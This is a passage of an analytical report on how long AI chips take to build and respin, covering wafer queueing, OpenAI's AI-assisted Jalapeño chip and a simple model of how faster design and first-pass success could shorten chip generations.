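A build on a leading manufacturing process takes roughly five to eight months at ordinary production speed. Most of that time is wafer processing, during which the wafers spend much of their time in queues because factory owners keep their expensive machines busy. Customers who pay for priority can reportedly cut wafer processing time by up to half. Without queues, wafer processing might take about two weeks, but that estimate is based on a rough calculation and a promise from one new Japanese chipmaker.

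### The stages of a build

| Stage | AI processor on a leading process | Simpler chip on an older process |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mask | About 10 days | About 7 days |
| Processing the wafers | 14–20 weeks | 6–14 weeks |
| Testing and cutting the wafers | 1–4 weeks | Counted in the next row |
| Packaging and final testing | 6–10 weeks | 3–7 weeks |
| Bring-up | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |

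The mask times come from an industry survey reported in Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 article *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. Mask makers then needed about 7.3 days to make a 28-nanometre mask and expected to need 9.5 days at 10 and 7 nanometres. A chip needs dozens of masks, but a mask shop works on many at once, and the factory can start once it has the first few.

For wafers on advanced processes, the table uses a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association estimate, quoted by the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. The leading-process figures for the later stages are assumptions from Epoch AI's model of AI chip supply. They apply to chips packaged with CoWoS, the TSMC packaging family that includes Blackwell's package. A chip in an ordinary package should take less time.

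The older-process figures are also approximate. EmbeddedRelated reproduces a chart from the chipmaker NXP in which the factory accounts for 14 weeks of a 21-week cycle. It also quotes a smaller firm, Pericom, which in 2013 could turn finished wafers into packaged chips in three weeks or less. The stages before bring-up add up to about two to five months for the older process.

These times are for ordinary production, and a first build or a respin can be faster. In 2014, Eric Rentschler put a respin at two or three months, which would have been hard to achieve at ordinary production speed even on the processes of the time.

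### Why wafer processing takes months

A factory builds a chip one layer at a time. For a typical layer, machines clean the wafer, deposit a material on it and coat it with a light-sensitive film. A scanner then shines light through a mask to mark the layer's pattern on the film, and other machines etch away the unwanted material, strip off the film and inspect the result. Some layers also need a furnace, or a beam that implants atoms in the silicon. The Semiconductor Industry Association says the whole process can take up to 1,400 steps.

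The order is fixed, because each layer rests on the one below. Verification tests can run side by side, but a thousand extra machines cannot make the layers of one wafer at the same time. Engineers therefore estimate the time by multiplying:

wafer processing time = number of mask layers × days per layer

At 1.2 days per layer, a chip with 80 layers takes 96 days. Chipmakers keep their figures secret, so both the layer count and the time per layer are uncertain. Robert Leachman, who studies factory operations at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that factories averaged 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best took 0.8. EmbeddedRelated compares his figure with others from 2000 to 2019 and estimates one to two days, probably nearer two. At 0.8 to 2 days per layer, 80 layers would take 64 to 160 days.

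The number of layers has risen with each generation of chips. The 2017 article gives 40 to 50 for a 28-nanometre chip and about 60 at 14 and 10 nanometres, with 80 to 85 expected at 7. According to *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs*, by the consulting firm BCG, each new generation has historically had 5% to 15% more layers than the last. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) puts the typical processing time for a 2-nanometre chip at 120 days. That would fit 100 layers at 1.2 days each, though the 120-day figure comes from a company advertising a faster alternative.

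Better scanners can reduce the number of steps. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength than the light used before, so one exposure can draw a pattern that previously took several. TSMC says in *Optimized for Mobile and AI* that using EUV for more layers shortened the cycle for its 6-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis reports that when Intel tested a newer type of EUV scanner on metal wiring, one exposure replaced three exposures and more than 40 steps in total. But chipmakers have used much of the gain to make denser chips. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) puts Samsung's 3-nanometre process at 20 EUV layers and its 2-nanometre process in the high twenties.

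### Why wafers wait

Wafers travel through the factory in groups called lots, usually of 25. Each lot waits in a queue at almost every machine, and this waiting is the largest part of the cycle, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

Queueing theory explains why the wait grows so quickly as a factory fills up. In the simplest model, lots arrive at one machine at random, and the machine takes a randomly varying time, on average s, to process each. Let ρ be the machine's utilisation, the share of time it is busy. A new lot finds ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it on average. It waits s for each of them and then needs s for its own processing:

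average time at the machine = sρ/(1 − ρ) + s = s/(1 − ρ)

A batch of wafers that needs an hour of work will spend 2 hours at a machine that is busy 50% of the time, 5 hours at 80%, 10 hours at 90% and 20 hours at 95%.

The busier a machine normally is, the longer it takes to catch up after a breakdown. Suppose a machine stops for ten hours. If it normally runs at 80% of capacity, eight hours of work pile up, and the machine clears them in 40 hours using its spare 20%. At 95%, 9.5 hours of work pile up and only 5% of capacity is spare, so catching up takes 190 hours, and the machine may well break down again before then.

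Real factories do better than this model because several similar machines usually share a queue. In a high-variability example from the *FabTime Newsletter* (2025), published by the factory-software supplier INFICON, a factory has to keep its busiest machines at about 80% utilization to hold the total cycle to three times the processing time. A commenter on Semiconductor Engineering's article says that good factories often aim for two to three times the processing time. If that holds at 2 nanometres, a 120-day cycle contains 40 to 60 days of processing and 60 to 80 days of waiting.

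Chipmakers accept queues because they earn more when their factories are full. An executive at ASML, which makes lithography scanners, told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory running at very low utilisation could process wafers with almost no queues. But to get the same output at 50% utilisation as at 90%, it would need 1.8 times as many machines, and a single EUV scanner costs more than $150 million. TSMC (2026) named higher utilisation as one of the main causes of the rise in its gross margin to 66.2% in the first quarter of the year. Its chief executive expects demand for AI chips to exceed supply for years, according to All About Industries, so TSMC has little reason to leave machines idle.

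### Paying to go first

A customer in a hurry can pay the factory to move its lots ahead of others. Wccftech's *TSMC’s ‘Chip-for-Vaccine’ Swap To Delay Integrated Circuit Chip Production* lists three levels of service at TSMC: normal, hot and super hot runs. INFICON's *New Metric* describes two ways to prioritize a lot. The factory can put the lot at the front of each queue, where it still waits for the machine to finish its current job. Or staff can carry the lot from machine to machine and hold the next machine idle until it arrives, which is faster but wastes more capacity.

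The simple queueing model shows which jobs wait longer when others go to the front. The table assumes a machine that is busy 90% of the time and jobs that take an hour on average.

| Share of lots with priority | Average time for a priority lot | Average time for an ordinary lot |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 hours |
| 10% | 2.0 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 50% | 2.6 hours | 17.4 hours |

The average across all lots is ten hours in every row because changing the order does not speed up the machine. Priority works well when few lots have it. *Trade-offs in cycle time management*, a 1992 simulation study, also found that a larger share of priority lots sharply increased both the average and the spread of the other lots' times.

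Priority already shortens production on leading processes. SemiMedia's *TSMC shortens lead time for automotive chips* (2021) cites a Nikkei report that super hot runs cut TSMC's production cycle by up to 50%. This is roughly what one would expect if an ordinary cycle is two to three times the processing time, because halving it would then remove most or all of the waiting. Fudzilla's *TSMC squeezes chip supply as AI giants fight for N3 capacity* (2025) relays a JPMorgan estimate that rush orders make up about 10% of production and that some customers pay double the normal price. A year earlier, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Received Urgent Orders from Chinese Clients* (2024) reported a premium of up to 40%.

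Paying double for a test build costs a large chipmaker far less than a month's delay, which came to $50 million in the earlier worked example. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so doubling it adds $500,000 to $750,000 for a 25-wafer lot. Large chipmakers probably already pay for priority on first builds. If so, an AI developer could not save much more time this way.

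### Starting from part-finished wafers

A metal-only respin can skip most of the wafer processing if the factory has kept some wafers that it stopped processing before the metal wiring layers. The factory can finish those wafers once the new masks are ready. Suppose ten metal layers remain. Each needs at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the connections to the layer below, so at least 20 mask layers remain. At 1.2 days per mask layer, they would take at least 24 days instead of about four months.

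Pericom used this method in ordinary production. It kept a stock of partly processed wafers and could finish them as any of several products in as little as five weeks. Its chips were much simpler than an AI processor, but the method doesn't depend on transistor size. It suits repairs like the reported fix for Nvidia's Blackwell, which changed the top few metal layers of the main chip.

The saving depends on guessing in advance which layers a fix will change. Stored wafers are useless if the bug requires new transistors or new wiring below the point where the factory stopped. A firm can spread the risk by stopping some wafers early and others late. Since each stored wafer costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, a designer who expects to need a respin should usually store some.

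### Can a factory process wafers one at a time?

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, wants to compete with TSMC on speed. At a conference in August 2025, it said its factory would process a 2-nanometre wafer in 50 days, compared with the usual 120, and a priority lot in 15.

Its main change is to process wafers one at a time at every step. Most factories use some machines, such as furnaces and acid baths, that treat one or more whole lots together. These machines handle many wafers per hour, but lots have to wait until there are enough to fill a batch, and then queue at the next machine because they arrive together. Processing wafers one at a time removes both delays. It also allows smaller lots, so each wafer spends less time waiting for the others in its lot. Slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus cite a simulation from 2000 in which cycle time fell by 40% in one case and 60% in another,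 the latter apparently with lots of 13 wafers instead of 25. Koike, who published that simulation, now runs Rapidus.

Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* points out that some machines handle fewer wafers per hour with this method, which makes production more expensive and could even lengthen the cycle. The equipment is also more complex.

Rapidus has shown that it can make transistors quickly in a nearly empty factory. Its first lot entered the line in June 2025, and 12 days later, by 10 July, it had working 2-nanometre transistors, according to Converge Digest. Rapidus (2025) confirmed later that month that it had begun measuring the electrical behaviour of its prototype wafers. But test transistors need far fewer wiring layers than a finished processor, and wafers don't have to queue for machines in an empty factory. Working this quickly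 will be harder once the factory is full. Rapidus plans to start mass production in 2027 at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. Futurum Group still treats the halved turnaround as a target that Rapidus has not yet backed with data.

In the early 1980s, the computer maker Commodore owned a small chip factory. One of its production engineers recalled that the factory usually took a few weeks to make a design but could do it in four days in an emergency. The process had about seven mask layers, so four days is about 0.57 days per layer. At that rate, 100 layers would take 57 days, close to what Rapidus promises for an ordinary lot. Because Commodore owned the factory, its engineers could set other work aside. A rich AI developer could do the same by building or reserving a small production line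 for test chips, if it accepted that the machines would often stand idle. Rapidus may eventually offer something similar, since heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* says the company will first look for customers who want custom chips in small quantities.

#### Drawing the pattern without a mask

Mask shops draw masks with electron beams. A factory could use the same kind of beam to draw the pattern directly on the wafer, which would save the time and cost of making masks.

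Electron beams are far too slow for volume production at this density. A multi-beam machine that Semiconductor Engineering described in 2017 needed ten hours to draw one mask. A mask holds the pattern for a single exposure, and a scanner repeats a full-size exposure about 70 times to cover a wafer. At the same drawing speed, a beam machine would need about 700 hours to pattern one layer of one wafer. An optical scanner patterns 275 wafers an hour, which is nearly 200,000 times as fast.

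A test build needs fewer copies. If the machine drew only one of the 70 areas, 80 layers would take 800 hours, or about 33 days, which is still longer than the ten-day wait for masks. The method looks better for a metal-only respin that changes, say, six mask layers, because the machine could draw one area in 60 hours. Beams could therefore help most with small repairs, although this estimate assumes that drawing on a wafer is as fast as drawing on a mask, and it might be faster or slower.

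### What would remain without any waiting?

The 40 to 60 days of processing estimated earlier is longer than the physical minimum because it includes time wafers spend waiting for the rest of their lot. Leachman explained that a scanner needs only one minute per wafer, but a lot of 25 may take 45 minutes, since no wafer can leave until all of them have gone through. If the wafers follow one another at one-minute intervals, a wafer travelling alone would finish in about 21 minutes.

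The number of steps gives a rough minimum build time. If a process has 1,400 steps and a lone wafer needs an average of 15 minutes for each, including loading and transport, the total is 350 hours, or about 15 days. Rapidus's promise for priority lots implies almost exactly this average, so it is conceivable but leaves almost no time for queues, repairs or repeated steps.

Physics and chemistry set the length of many steps. Atomic layer deposition builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and each layer needs its own cycle of gases. Furnace steps last until atoms have moved or reacted as intended. Some etches must run slowly to remove one material and leave its neighbour intact. More heat would speed up many reactions but could ruin the transistors already on the wafer. A better engineer could look for faster chemistry or a process with fewer steps, but a changed process may produce slightly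 different transistors, so the factory would have to measure them again and update the process design kit.

Masks and packaging also have minimum times. If the first masks took two days, the wafer 15 days, and packaging and testing a week, a build would take 24 days before bring-up. The figures for masks and for packaging and testing are optimistic guesses, and a firm would have to keep machines and staff idle at every stage to come near them. With only priority lots, which already work at the leading edge, wafer processing would take 7 to 10 weeks and the whole build probably three to five months.

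### What could AI speed up?

AI could help most directly with scheduling. How long lots wait depends on how full the factory is, how irregularly lots arrive and how much processing times vary. In a common approximation, halving the variability in arrivals and processing times halves the wait. At 90% utilisation, the average time in the one-machine model would then fall from 10 hours to 5.5. AI might achieve some of this reduction by predicting breakdowns, choosing better times for maintenance and releasing lots more evenly.

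But the factory's owner could take the gain as extra output. With half the variability, the machine could run at about 95% and keep the old ten-hour average, giving the owner 5% more wafers to sell. INFICON recommends cycle-time improvement to factory managers partly for this reason. As long as customers want more chips than TSMC can make, better scheduling may well lead to more chips rather than quicker builds.

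There is little evidence from working factories. INFICON reported in February 2025 that its scheduling and tracking software had improved logistics and reduced handling errors at a Wolfspeed chip factory. INFICON did not report any change in cycle time or attribute the improvement to AI.

#### From a working sample to volume production

Yield probably matters more than scheduling for producing chips in large numbers. A team can learn whether its design works from a handful of good chips, even if most of the wafer is bad. Before the chip can be sold, the factory has to adjust its machines until enough chips on each wafer are good. Futurum Group says reaching a commercial yield now takes about a year after tape-out on advanced processes, compared with three to six months on mature ones.

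AMD announced in April 2025 that it had taped out its Venice server processor and brought it up on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and that it planned to launch the chip the next year, according to a press release on SemiWiki. The planned launch was therefore at least eight months after AMD had a working sample. The process was new, so TSMC probably needed part of that time to get ready.

A project goes through this ramp only once, even if it needs three builds. Adding R, the time from the last working sample to volume production, to the earlier formula gives D + nB + R. Fewer respins reduce nB but may not shorten R.

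Engineers improve yield by changing a step, processing more wafers and measuring the result. If they have to wait for finished wafers each time, a 120-day cycle allows three rounds a year and a 50-day cycle allows seven. Simulation can replace some of the rounds. SemiAnalysis described in July 2025 how Lam Research, which makes deposition and etching machines, simulates the gases inside them to predict good settings and use fewer test wafers. Rapidus intends to go further by measuring every wafer separately and training AI models on the data. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports the benefit as the company's expectation, and Rapidus will need to process many more wafers to test it.

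Bring-up should gain more from faster thinking than any other part of the build. Tests run at the chip's full speed, so engineers spend much of their time deciding what to test, writing software and working out why something failed. Human engineers needed only 22 days for Google's first TPU, a simple chip. An AI that prepared all the tests in advance and read the results as they came in might need only days for a chip with no serious faults. Some tests would still take a fixed time. Chipmakers commonly check reliability by running chips hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. A developer that wanted the computing power urgently could start using the chips before that test ended.

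## What has AI changed in real chip projects so far?

AI seems to have helped cut the design time of at least one advanced chip by about half. OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out of Jalapeño, its first AI processor, in nine months, using its own models for part of the work. The first chips ran language models within weeks of leaving the factory, but OpenAI still ordered a second build. There is little evidence so far that AI makes a chip more likely to succeed at the first build.

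### When did work on Jalapeño begin?

Jalapeño is an inference chip that runs finished AI models to answer users. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI did not design it to train new models and still depends on Nvidia and others for training. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom, a chip company that helps others turn their designs into products.

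Published accounts of how long OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took differ mainly because they count from different events. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives less than 20 months from the first architecture to the first chip, and explains that the nine months began with the first RTL code.

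| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | Shan and colleagues |
| Autumn 2024 or later | Architects begin the design | Less than 20 months before the first chips |
| About February 2025 | Engineers write the first RTL code | Nine months before tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out of the first build, A0 | Shan and colleagues |
| May 2026 | First chips come back | Infobae |
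| By 25 August 2026 | Second build, B0, is in the factory | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | OpenAI |
| 2027 | Planned growth to volume production | Shan and colleagues |

TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype*, from early 2025, supports these dates. It reported that OpenAI planned to send its first design to TSMC that year.

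Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, gives a start date that doesn't fit the nine-month design timeline. In Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used*, he says the models improved enormously between "when we started that work, back in November 2025" and tape-out. If the design had begun then, OpenAI would have had to fit nine months of design and a factory build into the six months before the first chips arrived in May. He may have misspoken or meant some smaller piece of work. OpenAI's announcement also states the nine-month claim more loosely, as "from design to production in nine months". Production had not started nine months in, and OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for it in August.

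The build took about six months, from November to May, which is ordinary for a leading process. Ho says getting from first RTL code to tape-out used to take 18 months to two years. Including a six-month build, the wait from first code to first chip fell from 24–30 months to 15. Halving the design time therefore shortened the whole wait by 38% to 50%.

### What did the AI do?

AI helped most early in the design, when engineers write and revise the code that describes the chip. OpenAI's team used XLS, an open-source tool that began at Google. An engineer describes a circuit in something close to an ordinary programming language, and XLS converts this into Verilog, a standard language for RTL. This approach suited the models of the time. Chris Leary of OpenAI says in Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* that AI was much better at work that looked like software. The engineers could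 ask a model for several versions of a circuit, measure each one and ask for changes.

The clearest measured gains are in arithmetic circuits. In a later post on chip design, OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of standard logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by 10% in the matrix unit, which does most of the multiplying. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Shan and colleagues give 8% for the vector unit, based on what OpenAI said in August. The two vector unit estimates may cover different things, since the higher one counts only standard logic cells.

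OpenAI calls these changes "silicon proven" because the circuits worked in the physical chip, so they are the best evidence so far that AI can improve hardware and not just a simulation of it. But arithmetic is the easiest part of a chip to check. A smaller multiplier has to give the same answers as the old one. That gives engineers an exact specification, and proof tools handle such comparisons well. Intel's execution cluster suited proof for much the same reason. The logic that decides when blocks may use a shared memory has no such simple standard of correctness.

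Smaller circuits also don't reduce the number of builds. They let a designer fit more computing into the same area, but each rewrite of a circuit carries a small risk of adding an error that verification must catch. First-pass success depends on how many serious errors remain at tape-out. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says AI shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, but gives no figures for bugs found or missed.

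#### What people did

An average of fewer than 100 people at OpenAI worked on Jalapeño over 20 months, or less than about 170 person-years. An Intel processor in the 2000s took at least 1,000. The comparison is unfair to Intel because OpenAI's figure apparently leaves out Broadcom's engineers, who did much of the physical design. AI contributed much less to that later work than to the earlier stages. Before tape-out, the team used commercial software to run the industry's standard checks on signal timing and electrical interference. Ho told Tom's Hardware that there is "no real alternative today".

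It's hard to say how much of the saved time was due to AI. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI spent a lot of money and hired unusually good engineers, and Ho says the team made pragmatic trade-offs. It didn't stack chips on top of one another, for example, or use optical connections in the package. Google had also moved quickly a decade earlier, taking only 15 months to get its first TPU, a much simpler chip, from design to use. Ho thinks harder chips will take longer than nine months, but less time than they would have without AI. That is a reasonable view from someone who has run such projects, but nobody has designed the same chip with and without AI to measure the difference.

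The models also improved during the project. OpenAI began with o3-mini in early 2025. Infobae reports that towards the end, the team had early versions of GPT-6 Astra that could work directly in Verilog and were close to running some design tools by themselves. The team had weaker models for most of the nine months before tape-out, so Jalapeño probably understates what AI could now contribute to a design. OpenAI's second-generation chip, which was approaching tape-out when Ho gave his interview, should be a better test, although it will be difficult to separate the effect of better models from that of the experience the engineers gained on the first chip.

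#### Faster work on the finished chip

AI also helped with bring-up. OpenAI's models wrote and tuned kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of an AI model on the chip. Infobae reports that in one test of attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, performance rose from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. The starting point was so low that the first version can hardly have been tuned, so a comparison with expert work is more informative. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by OpenAI's specialists.

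The team also got three large models working at high performance within two months, though it had not originally planned to run them on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* describes those two months as the time between the A0 sample and OpenAI's talk at the Hot Chips conference in late August. That would put the sample in June, a month later than Ho's account, though the engineers may have started on those models only after the first tests.

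These results are about software. Linking a crash to a fault in the silicon is a different task, and it depends on what the chip can record. Shan and colleagues say A0 had only limited tracing (recording of events inside the chip) and that B0 improves it, probably because of what the engineers learned from running A0.

OpenAI also had a simulator, which predicts the chip's performance to within 5% of the measured result. It isn't clear whether the simulator was that accurate before the first chips came back, because the engineers may have used measurements from A0 to correct it. A simulator that predicts speed well may also fail to show that the chip occasionally gives wrong answers.

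### Why did OpenAI build Jalapeño again?

The first build seems to have worked. By 24 June, samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the clock speed and power planned for production. In August, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as systems using Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests and confirmed that models scored about as well on a set of maths problems when running on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips. Frequent calculation errors would probably have lowered those scores.

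OpenAI supplied the performance figures, so they need some care. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that Nvidia's GB300 still does 20–25% more work per package, and that Jalapeño's efficiency lead falls to about 1.5 times when Nvidia's system uses a common technique that predicts several words at once. Nvidia's newer Rubin processor is also a fairer comparison, because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Still, a new team's first chip that can compete with Blackwell at all is clearly useful.

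B0 reportedly delivers about 25% more performance per watt than A0. OpenAI's June and August posts don't mention the second build, so the reason for it is uncertain. Tom's Hardware speculates that so large a gain may point to design oversights in A0, but it doesn't identify a fault. According to its *Hot Chips 2026*, the laboratory chips ran at 1.70 GHz and OpenAI planned to reach up to 1.80 GHz. That is only 6% faster, and a faster clock uses more power, so it can't explain most of the gain. The engineers may have improved a sound chip by finding ways to stop idle circuits from wasting energy. Or they may have repaired slow signal paths that had forced them to run A0 at a higher voltage, which would be closer to fixing a mistake.

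The gain could justify another build even if A0 had no serious fault. Shan and colleagues say data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money does. A 300-megawatt site full of B0 chips would do as much work as 375 megawatts of A0 chips. For OpenAI, that may be worth new masks and a few months' delay, and the company could use its A0 chips to prepare the software while it waited.

B0, the second build, was in the factory no more than about three months after the first A0 chips came back. The engineers may have started revising the design while the factory was still making A0. If B0 also takes six months, its first chips should arrive between about November 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI planned to start deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, so the first systems may well use A0 and later ones B0 as production grows in 2027.

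In the latest news on deployment, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report from The Information on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of its Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Shan and colleagues put the power of a 128-chip system at roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would be enough for about 240,000 chips. Talks on that scale suggest that OpenAI expects to make Jalapeño in large numbers, but they don't show how many chips are in use.

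Jalapeño would probably count as a first-build failure in the Siemens survey. If B0 is the version OpenAI makes in volume, the project needed two builds, and an engineer answering the survey might list power consumption as the flaw that led to the respin. An engineer who regarded the first A0 systems as production could instead answer that the project needed one build. The likelier answer, two, would put a chip that ran advanced AI models within weeks in the same category as one that never switched on.

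### AI designs that have yet to prove themselves in silicon

AMD may be the next to test AI-written circuits in a major product. OpenAI says its model improved parts of AMD's leading graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The model rewrote the RTL code, then used Synopsys software to check that each block behaved as before. AMD has included some of the changes in a design sent for manufacturing and saved others for later chips.

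AMD's engineers had already optimised these circuits heavily, so the result is harder to dismiss than a similar gain on a new design. OpenAI says the model made about a year's progress in less than five months, which is at least 2.4 times the usual pace. But the "up to" figure is the best case, and the figures come from the company whose model did the work. Until AMD tests the finished chips, the evidence that the new circuits work comes from Synopsys's checks.

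Smaller firms have used AI to design entire processors in much less time. Architect Labs designed its processor, Redwood, in under two weeks and ran it on an FPGA. Running a design on an FPGA is a stronger test than simulation, partly because it can expose faults that arise when code is converted into a circuit, like those that spoiled the battery circuit described earlier. But it doesn't test the speed, power use or yield of a purpose-built chip.

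Verkor's AI agent, Design Conductor, designed a processor in 12 hours, and its successor spent 80 hours on a later design. Verkor checked the 12-hour processor in simulation, using an academic process kit, which imitates a manufacturing process for teaching and research. Before the processor could be manufactured, an engineer would have to redo the layout with a real factory's kit and check it again. The processor also used RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions with many published designs and tests to draw on. An AI accelerator with a new architecture has fewer examples and ready-made checks.

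OpenAI ran a more systematic test on two small RISC-V processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, each model received the existing code and had to make the processor faster. In the other, it had to design a processor from written requirements. OpenAI simulated the results and gave a score of zero to any design that failed a check or took up more than 16 times the original area. It estimated the speed of the others as

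instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

and gave the best design a score of 1. This formula prevents a model from gaining by finishing an instruction in fewer cycles while making each cycle much longer. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs in total. With about the same amount of text to work with per run, its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average on both processors.

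All five models did better when they started from the requirements than when they improved the existing code. OpenAI thinks this may be partly because they could leave out features that do little for speed on the test programs, such as extra instructions and performance counters. This is reasonable for someone who wants a simple chip quickly, but a customer who needed those features would consider the design incomplete. The area limit was also very generous, and OpenAI estimated the clock speed without a physical layout. OpenAI says tighter limits would make the test more like real chip design.

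The average score is a poor measure of reliability. A model can score 0.5 because every design is correct but half as fast as the best one, or because half its designs are perfect and the rest don't work. A team can run the model again and keep the best design, as long as its checks catch the bad ones. The important number for first-pass success is how many designs pass every check and still contain a serious error. Simulation alone can't measure this, because these are the errors it missed.

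#### Claims from companies that sell the tools

Cadence and Synopsys, two of the largest makers of chip-design software, sold AI-assisted tools before language models became common. OpenAI is now entering this business. It is working with Synopsys to train a model, called GPT-Synopsys, to operate chip-design software the way experts do. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI also plans to offer businesses the more powerful version of its programming agent, Codex, that its chip team used.

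The speed claims for such tools generally come from the companies that sell them, and OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño and AMD also serve as advertising, though these claims can still be accurate. But a tool that finishes one task ten times as fast may save little time on a project if engineers spend most of their time on something else. Customers' records of time to tape-out, and of how many builds followed, would be much more useful than measurements of speed on a single task.

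### Why did first-pass success fall as AI use grew?

In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, more than 80% of participants used AI in verification beyond trials, yet first-silicon success had fallen to 5%. Most of the chips in the survey were probably too old for current AI to have affected them much, so the results don't show that AI caused the fall or that it failed to help.

If a chip went into production at the start of 2026 after 18 months of design and two six-month builds, its engineers would have started writing RTL in mid-2023. By the time they answered the survey, they might have been using AI every day, but on their next chip. Even Jalapeño, with its very short design phase, had not reached volume production by the end of 2026. The survey's 2028 round may be the first to include many chips designed with capable AI from the start.

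"Using AI" is also a broad description that might cover both an engineer who asks a chatbot to explain an error message and a team whose agents write most of its tests. Only 9% of participants called AI broadly integrated.

Even among newer chips, a link between AI use and respins would be hard to interpret. Teams may turn to AI because they are already behind schedule. Companies designing their first chips may be both more eager to use AI and more likely to need a respin. A team that saves time with AI might use it to add features. AI could also cause respins directly, by writing code or tests that look right but contain mistakes reviewers miss. The published totals don't show which, if any, of these is happening.

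Siemens could compare first-pass success between heavy and light users of AI, but its sample is too small for a reliable comparison. If 9% of the 320 chip engineers in the 2026 survey worked on teams with broadly integrated AI, the heavy-user group would have about 29 people. At a 5% success rate, one or two of them would report first-pass success. If AI doubled the rate, about three would, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. A large chipmaker could learn more from its own projects by counting the serious errors that reached the first chip in similar designs from before and after it adopted AI.

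## If AI made design almost instant, how much faster would chips improve?

If AI made chip design instant and changed nothing else, new generations of chips would arrive roughly twice as fast. If every chip also worked on the first build, new generations might arrive more than five times as fast as they do now. These figures come from a simple model with illustrative values. Growth in the computing power available to AI would probably speed up by less, because factories also have to improve their processes and make the new chips in large numbers.

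Slow builds limit how fast AI can improve through better chips, but not acceleration from better software alone, unless the software work itself needs more chips.

### A model of one generation

Suppose AI makes design, verification and repair s times as fast. The earlier formula, D + nB, then becomes

time per generation = D/s + nB

If the design time D is 18 months, a chip needs 2.5 builds on average, and each build takes six months including bring-up, then a generation takes 18 + 2.5 × 6 = 33 months at human design speed. These values are illustrative, but 18 months is the low end of the range that OpenAI's head of hardware called usual before AI, and six months is ordinary for a build on a leading process.

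| Design speed | Months with 2.5 builds | Months with one build | Gain from needing only one build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 33 | 24 | 1.4 times |
| Twice as fast | 24 | 15 | 1.6 times |
| 10 times as fast | 16.8 | 7.8 | 2.2 times |
| 100 times as fast | 15.2 | 6.2 | 2.5 times |
| Instant | 15 | 6 | 2.5 times |

Tenfold faster design alone makes a generation 2.0 times as fast (33/16.8), and first-pass success alone makes it 1.4 times as fast. Together they make it 4.2 times as fast. Instant design with a single build makes it 5.5 times as fast, the maximum in this model while a build takes six months. OpenAI took nine months from first code to tape-out for Jalapeño, which corresponds to the second row.

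The number of builds matters more as design gets faster. Avoiding one and a half builds saves nine months at any design speed, but that is 27% of a 33-month generation and 54% of a 16.8-month one. Speeding up design from 10 to 100 times human speed saves only another 1.6 months. A developer with very fast designers should therefore use some of that speed to check the design more thoroughly. At ten times human speed, tripling the time spent on design and checking adds 3.6 months, but the generation is still shorter overall if this avoids more than 0.6 of a build on average.

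AI probably won't get every chip right first time. The earlier estimate was that better reasoning could remove 40% to 80% of serious errors, which would raise the first-pass rate to between 17% and 80%, depending also on today's rate. If every second build then worked, a chip would need 1.2 to 1.83 builds on average. With tenfold faster design, a generation would take 9 to 12.8 months, so generations would arrive 2.6 to 3.7 times as fast as they do now. That range is slightly optimistic, because some second builds would fail too.

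People in the field have made guesses similar to the model's. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites interviewees who thought that an AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as a person might make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the following year. The model gives 2.2 to 5.3 times for the same thinking speed. This agreement is only weak support for the model, since the interviewees probably had the same delays in mind.

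### What if builds were faster too?

In the model, only the product of the number of builds (n) and the time per build (B) matters, so faster manufacturing can make up for less reliable design. Cutting the time per build from six months to 2.4 saves as much time as cutting the number of builds from 2.5 to one.

| Time per build | Human-speed design, 2.5 builds | Tenfold design, 2.5 builds | Tenfold design, one build |
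|---|---|---|---|
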